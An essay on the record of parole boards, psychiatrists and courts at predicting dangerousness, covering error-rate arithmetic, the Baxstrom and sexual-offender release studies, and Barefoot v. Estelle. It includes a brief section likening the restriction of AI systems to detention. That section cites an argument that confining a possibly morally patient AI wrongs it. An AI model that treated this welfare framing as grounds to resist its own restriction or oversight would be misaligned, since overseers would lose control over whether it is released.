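# How accurately parole boards and psychiatrists predict dangerousness, and what their record suggests for releasing AI systems from restriction

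## Predicting dangerousness and counting the errors

Preventive detention is the confinement of a person to stop harm they might do later, whereas punishment responds to harm already done. Every system of preventive detention eventually requires an official to decide whether to let someone out. A release decision is a decision to end or loosen confinement because the risk is judged acceptable, and it always rests on a prediction. In *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, a critique of the research methods of the time, Monahan quoted an earlier writer who called identifying dangerous people "the greatest unresolved problem the criminal justice system faces".

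The decision comes up in several legal settings. In discretionary parole, a board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of his sentence outside prison. Civil commitment is detention outside the criminal sentence, usually in a hospital, on the ground that a person is mentally disordered and dangerous. *The MacArthur Risk Assessment Study* (Heilbrun and Witte, 1999) explains that American commitment laws typically include both criteria, and that a person can meet the second by being a danger to himself, for instance by being too ill to find food and shelter. Some US states and several Australian ones also commit sexual offenders who have already served their whole sentence. According to the 2013 lecture *Throwing Away the Key*, Queensland's courts must consider reports from two psychiatrists before doing so. Such laws make sense only if some offenders carry a high risk and assessors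 can identify them; Hanson, Lee and Thornton, in *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, conclude from their own data that both are true. Under an indeterminate sentence for public protection, the court sets a minimum term, after which the prisoner stays in prison until a parole board accepts that the risk is low enough.

Three U.S. Supreme Court decisions set the legal rules for civil commitment. Kenneth Donaldson spent almost 15 years in a Florida state hospital, although its superintendent conceded that he knew of no dangerous act Donaldson had ever committed. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the justices held unanimously that a state cannot, without some further justification, confine a harmless person who can live safely outside, alone or with the help of willing family and friends. They left open whether a state may confine a harmless person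 in order to treat him. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the court required "clear and convincing" evidence for indefinite commitment, which is more than the balance of probabilities used in ordinary civil suits and less than the criminal standard. It reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides, and that the individual should carry less of it because he has more to lose. The court did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because it doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness to that standard, and partly because it expected later professional review to correct wrongful commitments. *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) allowed states to commit sexual offenders after their sentences. Two years later, Heilbrun and Witte could not yet say whether anyone committed in this way would ever be released.

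### The two-by-two table

"Dangerous" is an awkward word for researchers because it combines the harm people fear, its probability and the facts that point to it. A court still has to answer yes or no. To score yes-or-no predictions, researchers choose a type of harm (a violent offence, say) and a period (say five years), follow people for that period, and sort them into four cells by whether they were predicted to cause the harm and whether they did.

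| | Did the harm | Did no such harm |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted dangerous | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Predicted safe | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

A false positive is a person predicted to be dangerous who would not have done the harm if released. The base rate is the share of the whole group that would do the harm within the period if released.

Sensitivity, specificity and the false positive rate use column totals as their denominators. Sensitivity is the share of people who would do harm that the prediction flags. Specificity is the share of people who would not do harm that it clears, and the false positive rate is the share of that same group that it flags. Other measures use row totals. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to do the harm, and the false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not. The negative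 predictive value is the share of cleared people who turn out to be harmless. The row measures are more useful to an official deciding a case, who has the prediction but does not yet know the outcome. *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, 2013) likewise describes sensitivity and specificity as backward-looking and of little direct use to clinicians.

Suppose 1,000 people come up for release and 100 of them would commit a violent offence if let out, a base rate of 10%. If the assessor's sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, he correctly flags 75 of those 100 and wrongly flags 225 of the other 900. Three in four of the 300 people he flags would not commit a violent offence.

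If the same assessor judges 10,000 people, and still only 100 of them are dangerous, the base rate is 1%. He still identifies 75 of the dangerous people, but he also flags 2,475 harmless ones. About 97% of the people he flags would have hurt nobody.

| Measure | Formula | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 75% | 75% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 75% | 75% |
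| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 25% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 25% | 2.9% |
| False discovery rate | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | 75% | 97.1% |
| Negative predictive value | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 96.4% | 99.7% |
| Number needed to detain | 1 ÷ positive predictive value | 4 | 34 |

Bayes's theorem explains why a flag is less reliable when fewer people are dangerous. *Further Comments on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions* (Mossman, 1994) sets out the theorem in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged person is dangerous equal the odds before the assessment multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For an assessor with a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, the ratio is 3. At a base rate of 10%, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3. At 1%, it raises them from 1 to 99 to 1 to 33. A flag from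 this assessor would be right half the time only if a quarter of the group were dangerous.

An assessor who is wrong about three flagged people in four may still know something about who is dangerous. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, illustrates this with an airport metal detector. If the alarm sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones, and one passenger in a thousand is armed, about 99% of the alarms are false, yet nobody would call the detector inaccurate. The overall share of correct answers is also a poor guide, because a detector that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time. In the first example above, releasing everyone gives the right answer for 900 people in 1,000, compared with 750 for the assessor.

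A metal detector is tolerable even if 99% of its alarms are false, because a false alarm delays a passenger by only a minute. But when a false alarm confines someone to a locked ward for years, even a method with real predictive skill may not be accurate enough to justify the confinement.

Base rates near 1% do occur in practice. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia*, a study of 13,806 patients discharged from hospital, tested a checklist of five easily available facts: sex, age, previous convictions, alcohol abuse and drug abuse. Of the 2,359 patients who scored below the cut-off, 2,353 had no conviction for violence within a year. This is mostly because almost nobody in the study had such a conviction. Even among patients above the cut-off, only about 1% did.

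### One name for two rates

The false positive rate in the worked example is 25% at both base rates, while the false discovery rate rises from 75% to 97%. Many older studies of violence prediction call the false discovery rate the "false positive rate" or "per cent false positives", and a reader who confuses the two can be wrong by a wide margin. Hart, Webster and Menzies (1993), in *Note on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions*, found that two major reviews of the field had calculated their rates differently. Mossman explains that Monahan, in his 1981 monograph, divided the number of false positives by the number of people clinicians had predicted to be violent, while Randy Otto, in his review of later studies, divided it by the number who turned out not to be violent.

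The same mistakes can produce very different error rates, as a study by Harry Kozol and colleagues that Monahan reviewed shows. Clinicians judged 49 people dangerous, and 35% of them acted violently within five years. They judged another 386 safe and were right about 92% of them. The 32 people wrongly judged dangerous were 65% of those flagged, but only about 8% of everyone in the study who was not violent. Both figures are correct, so a reader has to check the denominator to know which one is being reported.

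Researchers have disagreed about which of the two figures to publish. Hart and his colleagues favoured Monahan's because it gives the probability that a prediction of violence was wrong, which is what most people want to know. Mossman objected that this probability depends on the group as well as the test. He imagined a test with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%. Its positive predictive value is 36% among 1,000 people with a base rate of 10%, but 50% when the same test is used only on those whom another test has already flagged. Singh argues that the two figures are not comparable because they serve different purposes. He also warns that sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a method either, because sensitivity tends to rise and specificity to fall as the base rate rises. The worked example simplifies by holding both at 75% while the base rate drops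 tenfold, so it shows the arithmetic but is not a safe forecast for any real group.

### Thresholds, detention and what counts as harm

Most assessment methods produce a score or a degree of confidence, and someone then has to choose the cutoff above which a person counts as dangerous. Mossman reanalyzed a study that had scored 618 mentally ill offenders and compared the scores with their later conduct. A board that flagged only the highest-scoring of six groups would identify 41% of those who later reoffended violently, but would also flag 12% of those who did not. Flagging the top three groups would raise these figures to 72% and 31%, and flagging the top five would raise them to 95% and 75%. The choice of cutoff depends on how one weighs missing people who will reoffend violently against flagging people who will not.

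The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the whole line in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who did harm had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For these offenders it was about 0.77. Singh cautions that the AUC is an incomplete guide to accuracy because it measures only ranking. It leaves out calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates of harm that follow. If you doubled all of an instrument's probabilities, its AUC would stay the same, but a board that relied on the doubled probabilities would keep far too many people detained.

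The number needed to detain is the number of flagged people whom the authorities would have to hold to prevent one of them from doing the harm, assuming that detention does prevent it. It equals one divided by the positive predictive value. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, calculated it for a well-known violence-risk score with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 63%. If 17% of the group would be violent in some way, the number is 3.5. For assaults that involve a weapon or cause serious injury, with a base rate of 3.6%, it is 15. Buchanan doubts that better instruments would help much at such low rates, and notes that raising the sensitivity by a fifth only reduces the number to 13. Raising the specificity by a fifth would help more, because at low base rates nearly all the errors come from the large harmless majority. By the same formula, it would reduce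 the number to about ten, which is still a lot of people to detain to prevent one assault.

Singh observes that statistics cannot settle whether it is right to hold five people needlessly to stop a sixth. Steadman (1980) expressed the detainee's side of that question in his title, *Right Not To Be a False Positive*.

All these figures also depend on how hard the researchers looked for harm. The MacArthur study, which Heilbrun and Witte describe, followed 1,136 patients for a year after they left three American psychiatric hospitals. Official records alone showed serious violence by 4.5% of them. When the researchers added reports from the patients themselves and people close to them, the figure rose to 27.5%. If the assessor in the worked example evaluated this group, 12% of the people he flagged would be violent by the first count and 53% by the second. Most older studies relied on arrest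 records, so some of their false positives were presumably people whose violence was never recorded.

### Restriction and release of AI systems

AI developers face a similar decision. Restricting an AI system means withholding it from use, or limiting its users, its tools, its network access or its freedom to act unsupervised. Releasing it means ending or loosening those limits because the risk is judged acceptable. Release can be gradual, much as Donaldson's hospital allowed home visits and furloughs as well as discharge. Someone tests the model, or studies how it has behaved so far, and predicts whether it would do serious harm if released. A false positive is a model that stays restricted although it would have done no such harm. If the model is only a tool, the people who lose out from that mistake are those who could have used it.

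Restriction might also harm the model itself if it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient. Their main example is Emma, an imagined computer emulation of a human brain, whom a company confines to a secure laboratory for testing. They argue that confinement wrongs Emma just as it wrongs an innocent human prisoner. They recommend delaying the creation of dangerous systems until the ethical problems are resolved, rather than releasing such systems. That advice is of little help to someone who already has a capable system and does not know whether it is dangerous or has interests. Like a commitment court, that person must weigh possible victims against a possibly harmless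 detainee, though courts have not had to ask whether the detainee is the kind of being that can be wronged. Courts and the psychiatrists who advised them have long made such predictions, and some of the people they thought dangerous were released anyway, which allowed researchers to count how many did any harm.

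## When courts ordered the release of people judged dangerous

An official who detains a harmless person seldom learns of the mistake, because the person has no chance to show that they would have been harmless if released. Newspapers do report the opposite mistake, when someone is released and then commits violence. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes a man in Albany County, New York, whom a judge reluctantly released in 1973 on condition that he continue psychiatric care. Within a month police arrested him for stabbing another man to death. After this and three other cases, the local paper declared that officials who could not recognise dangerous patients should not hold their posts. Steadman observes that hardly anyone sees the false positives, so psychiatrists' habit of overpredicting violence goes almost unnoticed.

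Occasionally, though, a court has forced the authorities to transfer or release a whole group of people they wanted to keep. The most famous of these rulings came in the case of a prisoner in New York.

### The Baxstrom ruling and the 967 patients

Police in Rochester arrested Johnnie Baxstrom, 41, in October 1958. A court convicted him of second-degree assault and sentenced him to up to three years in prison. In June 1961 officials judged him mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora State Hospital, which the Department of Corrections ran for prisoners. His sentence expired that December, but the hospital kept him because psychiatrists from the state's Department of Mental Hygiene considered him too dangerous for a civil hospital, a state mental hospital outside the prison system.

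In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied Baxstrom equal protection of the law. The state let other people facing commitment have a jury decide whether they were mentally ill, but it had not given him that right. It had also held him in a corrections hospital after his sentence ended without a proper judicial finding that he was dangerously ill. The ruling concerned procedure and did not decide whether he was dangerous. A month later the state moved him to a civil hospital, and in May a jury found that he was not mentally ill. He moved to Baltimore and died there in June during a series of epileptic seizures.

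Starting in March 1966, the ruling led New York to move 967 other patients from Dannemora and Matteawan, its two hospitals for the "criminally insane", to 18 civil hospitals. The civil hospitals expected trouble, so they set up secure wards and offered their staff judo training.

Steadman, a researcher in New York's mental health department, reported the patients' outcomes in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* and later published a fuller account with his colleague Joseph Cocozza. The team obtained hospital records for all 967 patients and coded a sample of 246 in detail, made up of 199 of the 920 men and all 47 women. By October 1970, four and a half years after the transfers, half of the 967 were still in civil hospitals, about a third lived in the community, 14% had died and fewer than 1% were in jail or prison. Only 26 had returned to a secure hospital at any point, or 24 according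 to Steadman's later chapter.

The study's best-known finding is that 20% of the patients were assaultive. Steadman counted violent physical attacks on other people, including attacks that injured nobody, but excluded self-defence. In the civil hospitals, 15% of the patients took part in an assaultive incident before their first release. Another 5% had an assault on record afterwards, either in the community or during a later stay in an institution. So three-quarters of the assaultive patients had already been involved in an assault in hospital before they were first released.

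Of the sampled patients, 121 left hospital between 1966 and 1970, and they spent an average of 28.5 months in the community. Police arrested 21 of them (17%). The charges included 23 felonies, but courts convicted only nine people (7%), and three of the convictions were for felonies: grand larceny, possession of a dangerous weapon and robbery.

Arrests were a poor measure of danger. When the researchers looked again at 98 of the released patients, they found that half the convictions were for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy. Other patients had been readmitted to hospital, without being arrested, after attacks much like those that had led to arrests. The researchers therefore counted only violence against people, whether it led to arrest or readmission. By this count, 14 of the 98 had been violent. Seven were identified through arrest and seven through readmission, so arrest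 records alone would have missed half of them.

The team then looked for facts that could have identified those 14 beforehand, and age and criminal record worked best. Eleven of the 14 were under 50 and scored at least 5 out of 15 on the team's own scale of past offending, but 25 patients who did nothing violent also met both conditions. As a prediction rule, this has a sensitivity of 79% and a false positive rate of 30%, and 69% of the people it flags were not violent. It produces 28 errors in 98 cases, whereas predicting that nobody would be violent produces 14. The rule would probably do worse on new patients, since the researchers found it by searching the same records on which they tested it.

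Steadman also compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 others from the same two hospitals whose transfer psychiatrists had approved in the two years before the ruling. Over their first four years in civil hospitals, 6% of the approved patients had an assault on record, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. Among those who reached the community, police rearrested 12% of the approved patients and 17% of the Baxstrom patients.

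Steadman thought this comparison reflected well on the Baxstrom patients. It could equally suggest that the psychiatrists had some ability to judge dangerousness, because the patients they had held back were more than three times as likely to be assaultive. However, the men they had approved were ten years older on average, had less serious criminal records and died at a much higher rate. Sorting the patients by age and criminal record alone might have produced much of the same difference.

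### What the Baxstrom figures can prove

About half of the Baxstrom patients stayed in hospital throughout the study, where staff supervised and treated them. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the whole group would have behaved if the state had released them all in 1966. It does not prove that a state can safely free people whom psychiatrists call dangerous.

The study is a fair test of a narrower claim, the psychiatrists' view that these patients were too dangerous for a civil hospital. After the patients went to civil hospitals, nearly all of them stayed there or went home, and fewer than 3% returned to secure custody. We can't tell from the study whether an assault rate of 15% on the wards was high, because nobody had measured how often ordinary patients attacked people.

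Patients with assaults on their record left hospital almost as often as the others, so the 121 who reached the community were not simply the least violent of the sample. Release depended more on whether someone outside still took an interest in the patient after so many years. The low rate of violence after release is therefore more informative than it would be if doctors had picked only the safest patients, though patients with someone outside presumably also had more support.

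The patients' age is a more serious limitation. They were 47 years old on average when they moved, and had spent an average of 14 continuous years in hospitals for the criminally insane. The 26 who returned to secure custody were 33 on average. Steadman was by then studying 540 men, with an average age of 30, whom New York courts had found unfit to stand trial on felony charges. He thought these men were much more typical of the patients psychiatrists were then assessing. When the director of Matteawan assumed that Steadman wanted all such hospitals closed, Steadman replied that he had not meant that at all.

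Jonas Rappeport, a psychiatrist and chief medical officer of Baltimore's criminal and civil court, replied for the profession in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"*. He conceded that the doctors had overrated the danger, but stressed that they were wrong "at this time", suggesting that their predictions had been reasonable when made and had since gone out of date. All these patients, he said, had done something assaultive in the past, and people become less antisocial as they age. Had the patients spent an average of four years in hospital instead of 14, the predictions might have looked more realistic.

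Rappeport may well be right, but his argument does little to defend the detentions. A patient's danger in 1952 cannot justify holding him in 1966. If the predictions no longer held, somebody should have noticed, and for years nobody with the power to move these patients did. His argument works better as a defence of psychiatrists' skill at first assessments, which the Baxstrom transfers did not test. It also shows the hospitals' mistake, which was to treat a judgement about a younger man as permanently true of him.

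Rappeport also suggested that confinement had made the patients safer. He argued that people who have been through a long, unpleasant stay in a hospital or prison will control themselves to avoid going back, and that people whom professionals label as ill or dangerous gain an explanation for their behaviour that helps them restrain it. He admitted that the point about labels was an inference. If either effect is real, a low rate of violence after release does not prove that the patients would have been harmless without confinement. Some might have been correctly judged dangerous in 1952 and then changed by detention. That would also be a reason to release them once they had changed.

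An autopsy found that Johnnie Baxstrom had died of prolonged seizures, and there was evidence that he had stopped taking his medication after leaving hospital. Rappeport wrote that perhaps Baxstrom should have stayed in hospital because he was a danger to himself. Rappeport proposed that commitment depend less on an "evanescent" quality like dangerousness and more on whether a person can look after himself or has others to look after him. That would be easier to assess, but it is a different reason for detention, and it would not have justified sending anyone to a maximum-security hospital.

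A further objection is that many of these patients had never been the subject of a real prediction. Steadman describes the predictions as "implicit". Psychiatrists passed over the Baxstrom patients when choosing whom to transfer, which is not the same as examining each one and forecasting violence. In an institution that keeps people by default, a patient can stay for years because no doctor wants to sign the release form. The study is therefore better evidence about the institution than about the diagnostic ability of any one psychiatrist. The result still matters to anyone designing a system of release, because the patients lost just as many years whether the cause was a bad forecast or no forecast.

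### Other court orders

A few years later, *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971) forced Pennsylvania to move patients out of Farview, its maximum-security hospital. Thornberry and Jacoby followed these patients and reported in *The Criminally Insane* (1979) that about one in seven of those who reached the community injured somebody within four years. The figure for the Baxstrom patients was similar, at 14 in 98, so the New York result is unlikely to be peculiar to that state's hospitals. However, the Farview patients had also been confined for long periods, so the objection about outdated predictions applies to them too.

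During a court challenge to New York's law on detaining juveniles before trial, an injunction kept some juveniles free whom judges had just found dangerous. Fagan and Guggenheim (1996) compared them with similar juveniles whom judges had not marked for detention. Police rearrested the supposedly dangerous group more often, so the judges had some skill at prediction, but most of that group were not rearrested while their cases were pending. The predictions were recent and concerned individual young people, so neither old age nor long confinement can explain the false positives. The study covered too short a period to show who would have reoffended later.

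The prisoners spared execution by *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), which struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, are a weaker test of expert prediction. Marquart and Sorensen (1989) traced them across the country and found that only one of the more than 200 who later left prison killed again. But juries before 1972 generally condemned people for what they had done. Texas later required juries to decide whether a defendant would be violent in future, often after hearing psychiatric testimony. Parole boards had also chosen which of the spared prisoners to release. The result shows that a terrible crime is weak evidence of another killing decades later, but it provides little evidence of how accurately any expert predicts violence.

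### Sexual offenders freed despite a recommendation to commit

Laws that commit sexual offenders after their sentences provide a more direct test of expert judgement, because specialists assess each person against a legal definition. Some of the people they recommend for commitment go free because a prosecutor declines to file, the two sides settle, or a court is not persuaded.

*Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators*, by Lave and Zimring, reconstructs a California study from internal memoranda, emails and testimony. At the time, California committed sexual offenders for only two years at a time. To keep someone longer, the state needed two professionals who still considered him dangerous, and then had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Some men left the system at each renewal. Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at Atascadero State Hospital, and Kabe Russell, a social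 worker there, set out to trace those who had left without significant treatment, so that they could later compare them with treated men.

Padilla and Russell identified 121 such men and found adequate records for 93. At least two state evaluators had concluded that each man met the legal definition of a sexually violent predator. The men were about 50 on average, and their average score was six on Static-99, which estimates risk from facts such as age and previous offences. A score of six implied a 36% chance of a new conviction for a sexually violent offence within five years, and Padilla expected roughly that rate. The men spent an average of 4.7 years in the community, not counting time back in custody, and in that time police arrested six of the 93 (6.5%) for a sexual offence involving physical contact.

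In 2006 a public defender subpoenaed Padilla, who gave the figure under oath, and the state then halted the study. An investigator cleared Padilla and Russell of obtaining criminal records improperly, but the hospital's new director still ended the project, and the boxes of paper files did not survive. Lave and Zimring suspect that officials feared for the commitment programme and its budget, but acknowledge that they cannot know. The data files they eventually obtained from the state were too damaged to replicate the result, so the 6.5% rests on Padilla's memoranda and sworn testimony. With only 93 men, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 3% to 13%, but even 13% is far below 36%.

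Lave and Zimring collect similar findings from other states. In New Jersey, researchers followed 102 men whom two evaluators had recommended for commitment but whose cases the attorney general did not pursue. Over an average of six and a half years, 10.5% of them were convicted of a new sexual offence. In Minnesota, researchers looked at 161 offenders whom the prison system had referred for commitment but no court had committed. Within four years, 6.5% of them had a new conviction for a sexual offence. That rate was higher than the rate among offenders the prison system had not referred, so the referrals did identify people of above-average risk.

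The main contrary evidence is the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Six-Year Follow-Up of 135 Released Sex Offenders Recommended for Commitment* (2007). A review committee or another agency had referred these people under the state's commitment law in the 1990s, but prosecutors filed no petitions against them. Within six years, courts convicted 31 of them (23%) of a new sexual felony. Adding other violent felonies brings the figure to 33%, which Lave and Zimring at one point mistakenly give as the rate for sexual felonies. Eight of the 135 were later committed, and six received life sentences without parole for new crimes.

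Florida has the largest group. Psychologists there interview the offender, and a team of six other psychologists reviews their reports and makes a recommendation to the state's attorney. *A Study of the Efficacy of the Sexually Violent Predator Act* (Montaldi, 2015) examined 710 offenders whom the team had recommended for commitment but who later went free. Many had been free for between five and 14 years. Most had never been committed, and some had accepted supervision in a settlement with prosecutors. Montaldi, who had run the state's programme, judged their rate of sexual reoffending comparable to rates in other states. Three outside psychologists who reviewed Florida's data in 2013 concluded that its assessments systematically overestimated the risk. Lave and Zimring also cite a follow-up of 31 men who had completed treatment at Florida's commitment centre. One committed a new sexual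 offence within about two and a half years, whereas the rate projected using Static-99 was 26%.

| Group | Number followed | Length of follow-up | Outcome counted | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom patients, in hospital or outside | 246 sampled from 967 | 4 years | Any recorded assault | 20% | 6% of patients approved for transfer |
| Baxstrom patients released | 121 | 28.5 months outside, on average | Arrest for any offence | 17% | 12% of approved patients released |
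| Baxstrom patients released, second count | 98 | Up to about 4½ years | Violence leading to arrest or readmission | 14% | None |
| Dixon patients released | Over 400 | 4 years | Injury to another person | About 14% | None |
| Juveniles freed by injunction | Juveniles found dangerous by judges | Until their cases ended | Arrest | Fewer than half | Lower among similar juveniles not marked for detention |
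| *Furman* prisoners released | Over 200 | Varied | Another killing | One person | None |
| California, untreated | 93 | 4.7 years on average | Arrest for a contact sexual offence | 6.5% | 36% predicted by Static-99 |
| New Jersey | 102 | 6.5 years on average | Conviction for a sexual offence | 10.5% | None |
| Minnesota | 161 | 4 years | Conviction for a sexual offence | 6.5% | Lower among offenders not referred |
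| Washington | 135 | 6 years | Conviction for a sexual felony | 23% | Lower among all released sexual offenders |
| Florida, treated | 31 | 2.5 years | New sexual offence | 3% | 26% predicted by Static-99 |

The most important difference in the table is between the California and Washington results. Lave and Zimring explain it by age. The people in the Washington study averaged 38, compared with about 50 in California, and none of the 16 who were 50 or older when released had a new conviction for a sexual felony. Lave and Zimring write that the two sets of data are "perfectly consistent" once age is taken into account.

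Age probably explains part of the gap, but the numbers don't support a stronger claim. With only 16 people, a true rate of nearly 20% could still produce no convictions by chance. Risk in Washington also did not fall smoothly with age. Courts convicted 10 of the 34 people in their forties (29%), a higher rate than among those in their thirties. If half of Padilla's men were in their forties and were convicted at that rate, the California figure would have been about 15%, even if none of the older men reoffended. Differences in which offences were counted may explain some of the rest of the gap, since about a quarter of the Washington convictions were for crimes without physical contact, such as possessing child pornography.

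The people released may have been less dangerous than those who stayed confined. The California men went free because an evaluator, prosecutor, judge or jury declined to hold them again. Lave and Zimring answer that the released men had the same average age and Static-99 score as the men who stayed in. But a jury hears evidence that a checklist leaves out, and if juries tended to free the safer men, 6.5% is too low an estimate for those still inside. Prosecutors in Washington may likewise have filed petitions against the most dangerous people and let the others go, in which case even 23% would be too low for the people the state committed.

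Official records undercount sexual offences as they do other violence, so the true share of dangerous men is probably above 6.5%. But the undercount does not explain why the Static-99 forecast was too high, because it was a forecast of convictions. Padilla counted arrests, which should have produced a higher figure than convictions, and still found less than a fifth of the predicted rate.

Two accounts of sexual offenders released in Florida gave different impressions because they used different denominators. In 2013 the *Sun Sentinel* newspaper reported that for every offender the state had committed, nearly two others had gone free and then been arrested for a sexual crime. An opinion piece published by WLRN, a Florida broadcaster, replied that the state had screened and released about 31,000 sexual offenders over 14 years, and that about 1,400, or 5%, had a new arrest for a sexual crime.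 Both could be right, but screeners had cleared most of those 31,000 people, so neither figure measures how accurate the experts were about the people they wanted to commit.

At Washington's rate, a state would have had to detain between four and five people to prevent one conviction for a sexual felony within six years. At California's rate, it would have had to detain about 15 to prevent one arrest in nearly five years. According to Lave and Zimring, Kansas legislators had justified their commitment law by putting the risk between 50% and 90%. No group in the table comes near that range, although counts over five or six years understate lifetime risk and official records miss some crimes. One age band within the Washington study does reach it, since courts convicted five of the nine people under 25.

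## Clinicians' judgements followed up

Testing a clinician's skill requires a forecast about a particular person, made before anyone knows the outcome. For many of the Baxstrom patients, no clinician had ever made such a forecast.

In clinical judgement, a psychiatrist or psychologist typically reads a person's file, interviews them, and forms an impression of how likely they are to hurt someone, without using a fixed scoring rule. Monahan (1981), in *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, a guide for practising clinicians, explains that the assessor may rely on different facts for different people and combines them by intuition. According to Cohen (1996), interviews in the 1970s and early 1980s concentrated on one or two facts, usually the type of offence and the diagnosis. Geller and Lister (1978) read court-ordered psychiatric reports on defendants' fitness for trial and criminal responsibility,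 and found that 55% offered an opinion on dangerousness although the court had not asked for one.

Follow-up studies compare clinicians' forecasts of dangerousness with what people did later, but in the older studies clinicians had often made no explicit forecast. Mossman points out that Monahan usually treated a clinician's advice against release as a prediction of violence, though a doctor may oppose release for other reasons, such as unfinished treatment. Even a recorded forecast may be too rough to test well. Webster and his colleagues in Toronto (1984) repeated one of their studies partly because the first had used a crude four-point scale and had not checked whether different psychiatrists would give the same person the same rating.

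### Monahan's "one out of three"

Monahan concluded in 1981 that psychiatrists and psychologists were "accurate in no more than one out of three predictions of violent behavior". Those predictions covered several years and were about institutionalized people who had already been violent and had been diagnosed with mental illness.

The conclusion rested on a handful of studies from the 1970s, including the Baxstrom and Dixon follow-ups. Three others are more informative because they also followed people whom the clinicians had considered safe. Kozol's team in Massachusetts examined offenders most thoroughly, with at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker independently examining each of almost 600 offenders. At Patuxent, a Maryland institution for offenders with mental abnormalities, courts released 286 men against the staff's advice and 135 with their approval. In New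 York, Cocozza and Steadman (1976) followed defendants whom courts had found unfit to stand trial. Two psychiatrists had examined each defendant and judged 60% of them dangerous.

| Study | Follow-up | Outcome counted | Judged dangerous | Judged safe | AUC estimated by Mossman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozol and colleagues | 5 years | Serious assault | 35% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Patuxent staff | 3 years | Any new offence | 39–46% | 7% | 0.82 |
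| Cocozza and Steadman | 3 years | Arrest for a violent offence | 14% | 16% | 0.48 |

In all three studies, most people judged dangerous did not go on to do the harm the researchers counted. But the people Kozol's team flagged were more than four times as likely to commit a serious assault as the people it cleared, whereas the New York psychiatrists did no better than chance. "Wrong two times in three" is an accurate but incomplete description of Kozol's team, because the team had some skill at prediction.

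The Patuxent result is less reliable than Kozol's, though it looks the best of the three. Its figures include any new offence, violent or not. The men released with approval also received outpatient treatment on parole, so supervision may explain part of their low rate of new offences. Steadman, who studied men from the same institution, found that the staff could not identify dangerous inmates. Mossman estimated an AUC of 0.58 from Steadman's study, which is not significantly better than chance.

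The highest error rate in the early literature comes from a California study described in Monahan's earlier review. Officials used case histories and psychiatric reports to sort more than 7,000 parolees, and labelled one in five potentially aggressive. Over the next year, 3.1 per 1,000 of this group committed a violent crime, compared with 2.8 per 1,000 of the rest. Officials wrongly flagged 326 parolees for every one they flagged correctly. The labels were close to useless, but because only about 0.3% of all the parolees committed a violent crime that year, even a good method would have been wrong about most of the people it flagged.

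Monahan's two-thirds error rate covered only the people clinicians had flagged, not all their judgements. In a 1978 article he had argued that the long-term studies did not settle whether clinicians could judge emergency cases, which involve predicting violence over a few days. Most of his 1981 book, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, is about how to predict better. It offers clinicians 14 questions to work through and advises them to state a probability, such as a 50% chance of an assault within two weeks. Monahan thought legislators and judges should then decide whether that probability was high enough to detain someone. At the time, no American state had specified how probable violence had to be to justify commitment.

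### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether prosecutors could use such predictions to obtain a death sentence. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Texas law allowed a death sentence only if the jury found that he would probably commit further violence. The court had already upheld this law in *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), reasoning that the difficulty of such a prediction "does not mean that it cannot be made".

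Two psychiatrists who had not examined Barefoot testified against him, answering hypothetical questions about a man with his history. One, James Grigson, put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the justices that its own members could not make such predictions. It wrote in its brief, quoted in Prison Legal News' *Psychiatry Can't Predict Violent Behavior*, that long-term predictions of dangerousness "are wrong in at least two out of three cases".

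Six justices nevertheless allowed the testimony, and Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. The majority noted that the association had said psychiatrists were wrong most of the time, not always, and trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak predictions. They called Monahan the leading thinker on the subject and noted that he thought prediction might be possible in some circumstances. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, cited Monahan's finding that such testimony is "wrong two times out of three" and doubted that jurors would discount what a doctor told them.

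The figure fitted the case badly because it came mostly from mentally ill people who had moved to ordinary hospitals or gone home. A murderer whom a jury spares from execution will spend decades in prison, under guard. If serious violence is rarer there, more than two in three predictions of it will be wrong.

Later checks on prisoners suggest that experts often predict violence that does not occur. *Deadly Speculation* (2004), a report by the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, examined 155 prisoners whom prosecution experts had called future dangers at trial. According to prison records, eight of them (5%) had committed a serious assault. The organisation had an interest in the result, and many of the prisoners had lived on death row, where they had few chances to attack anyone.

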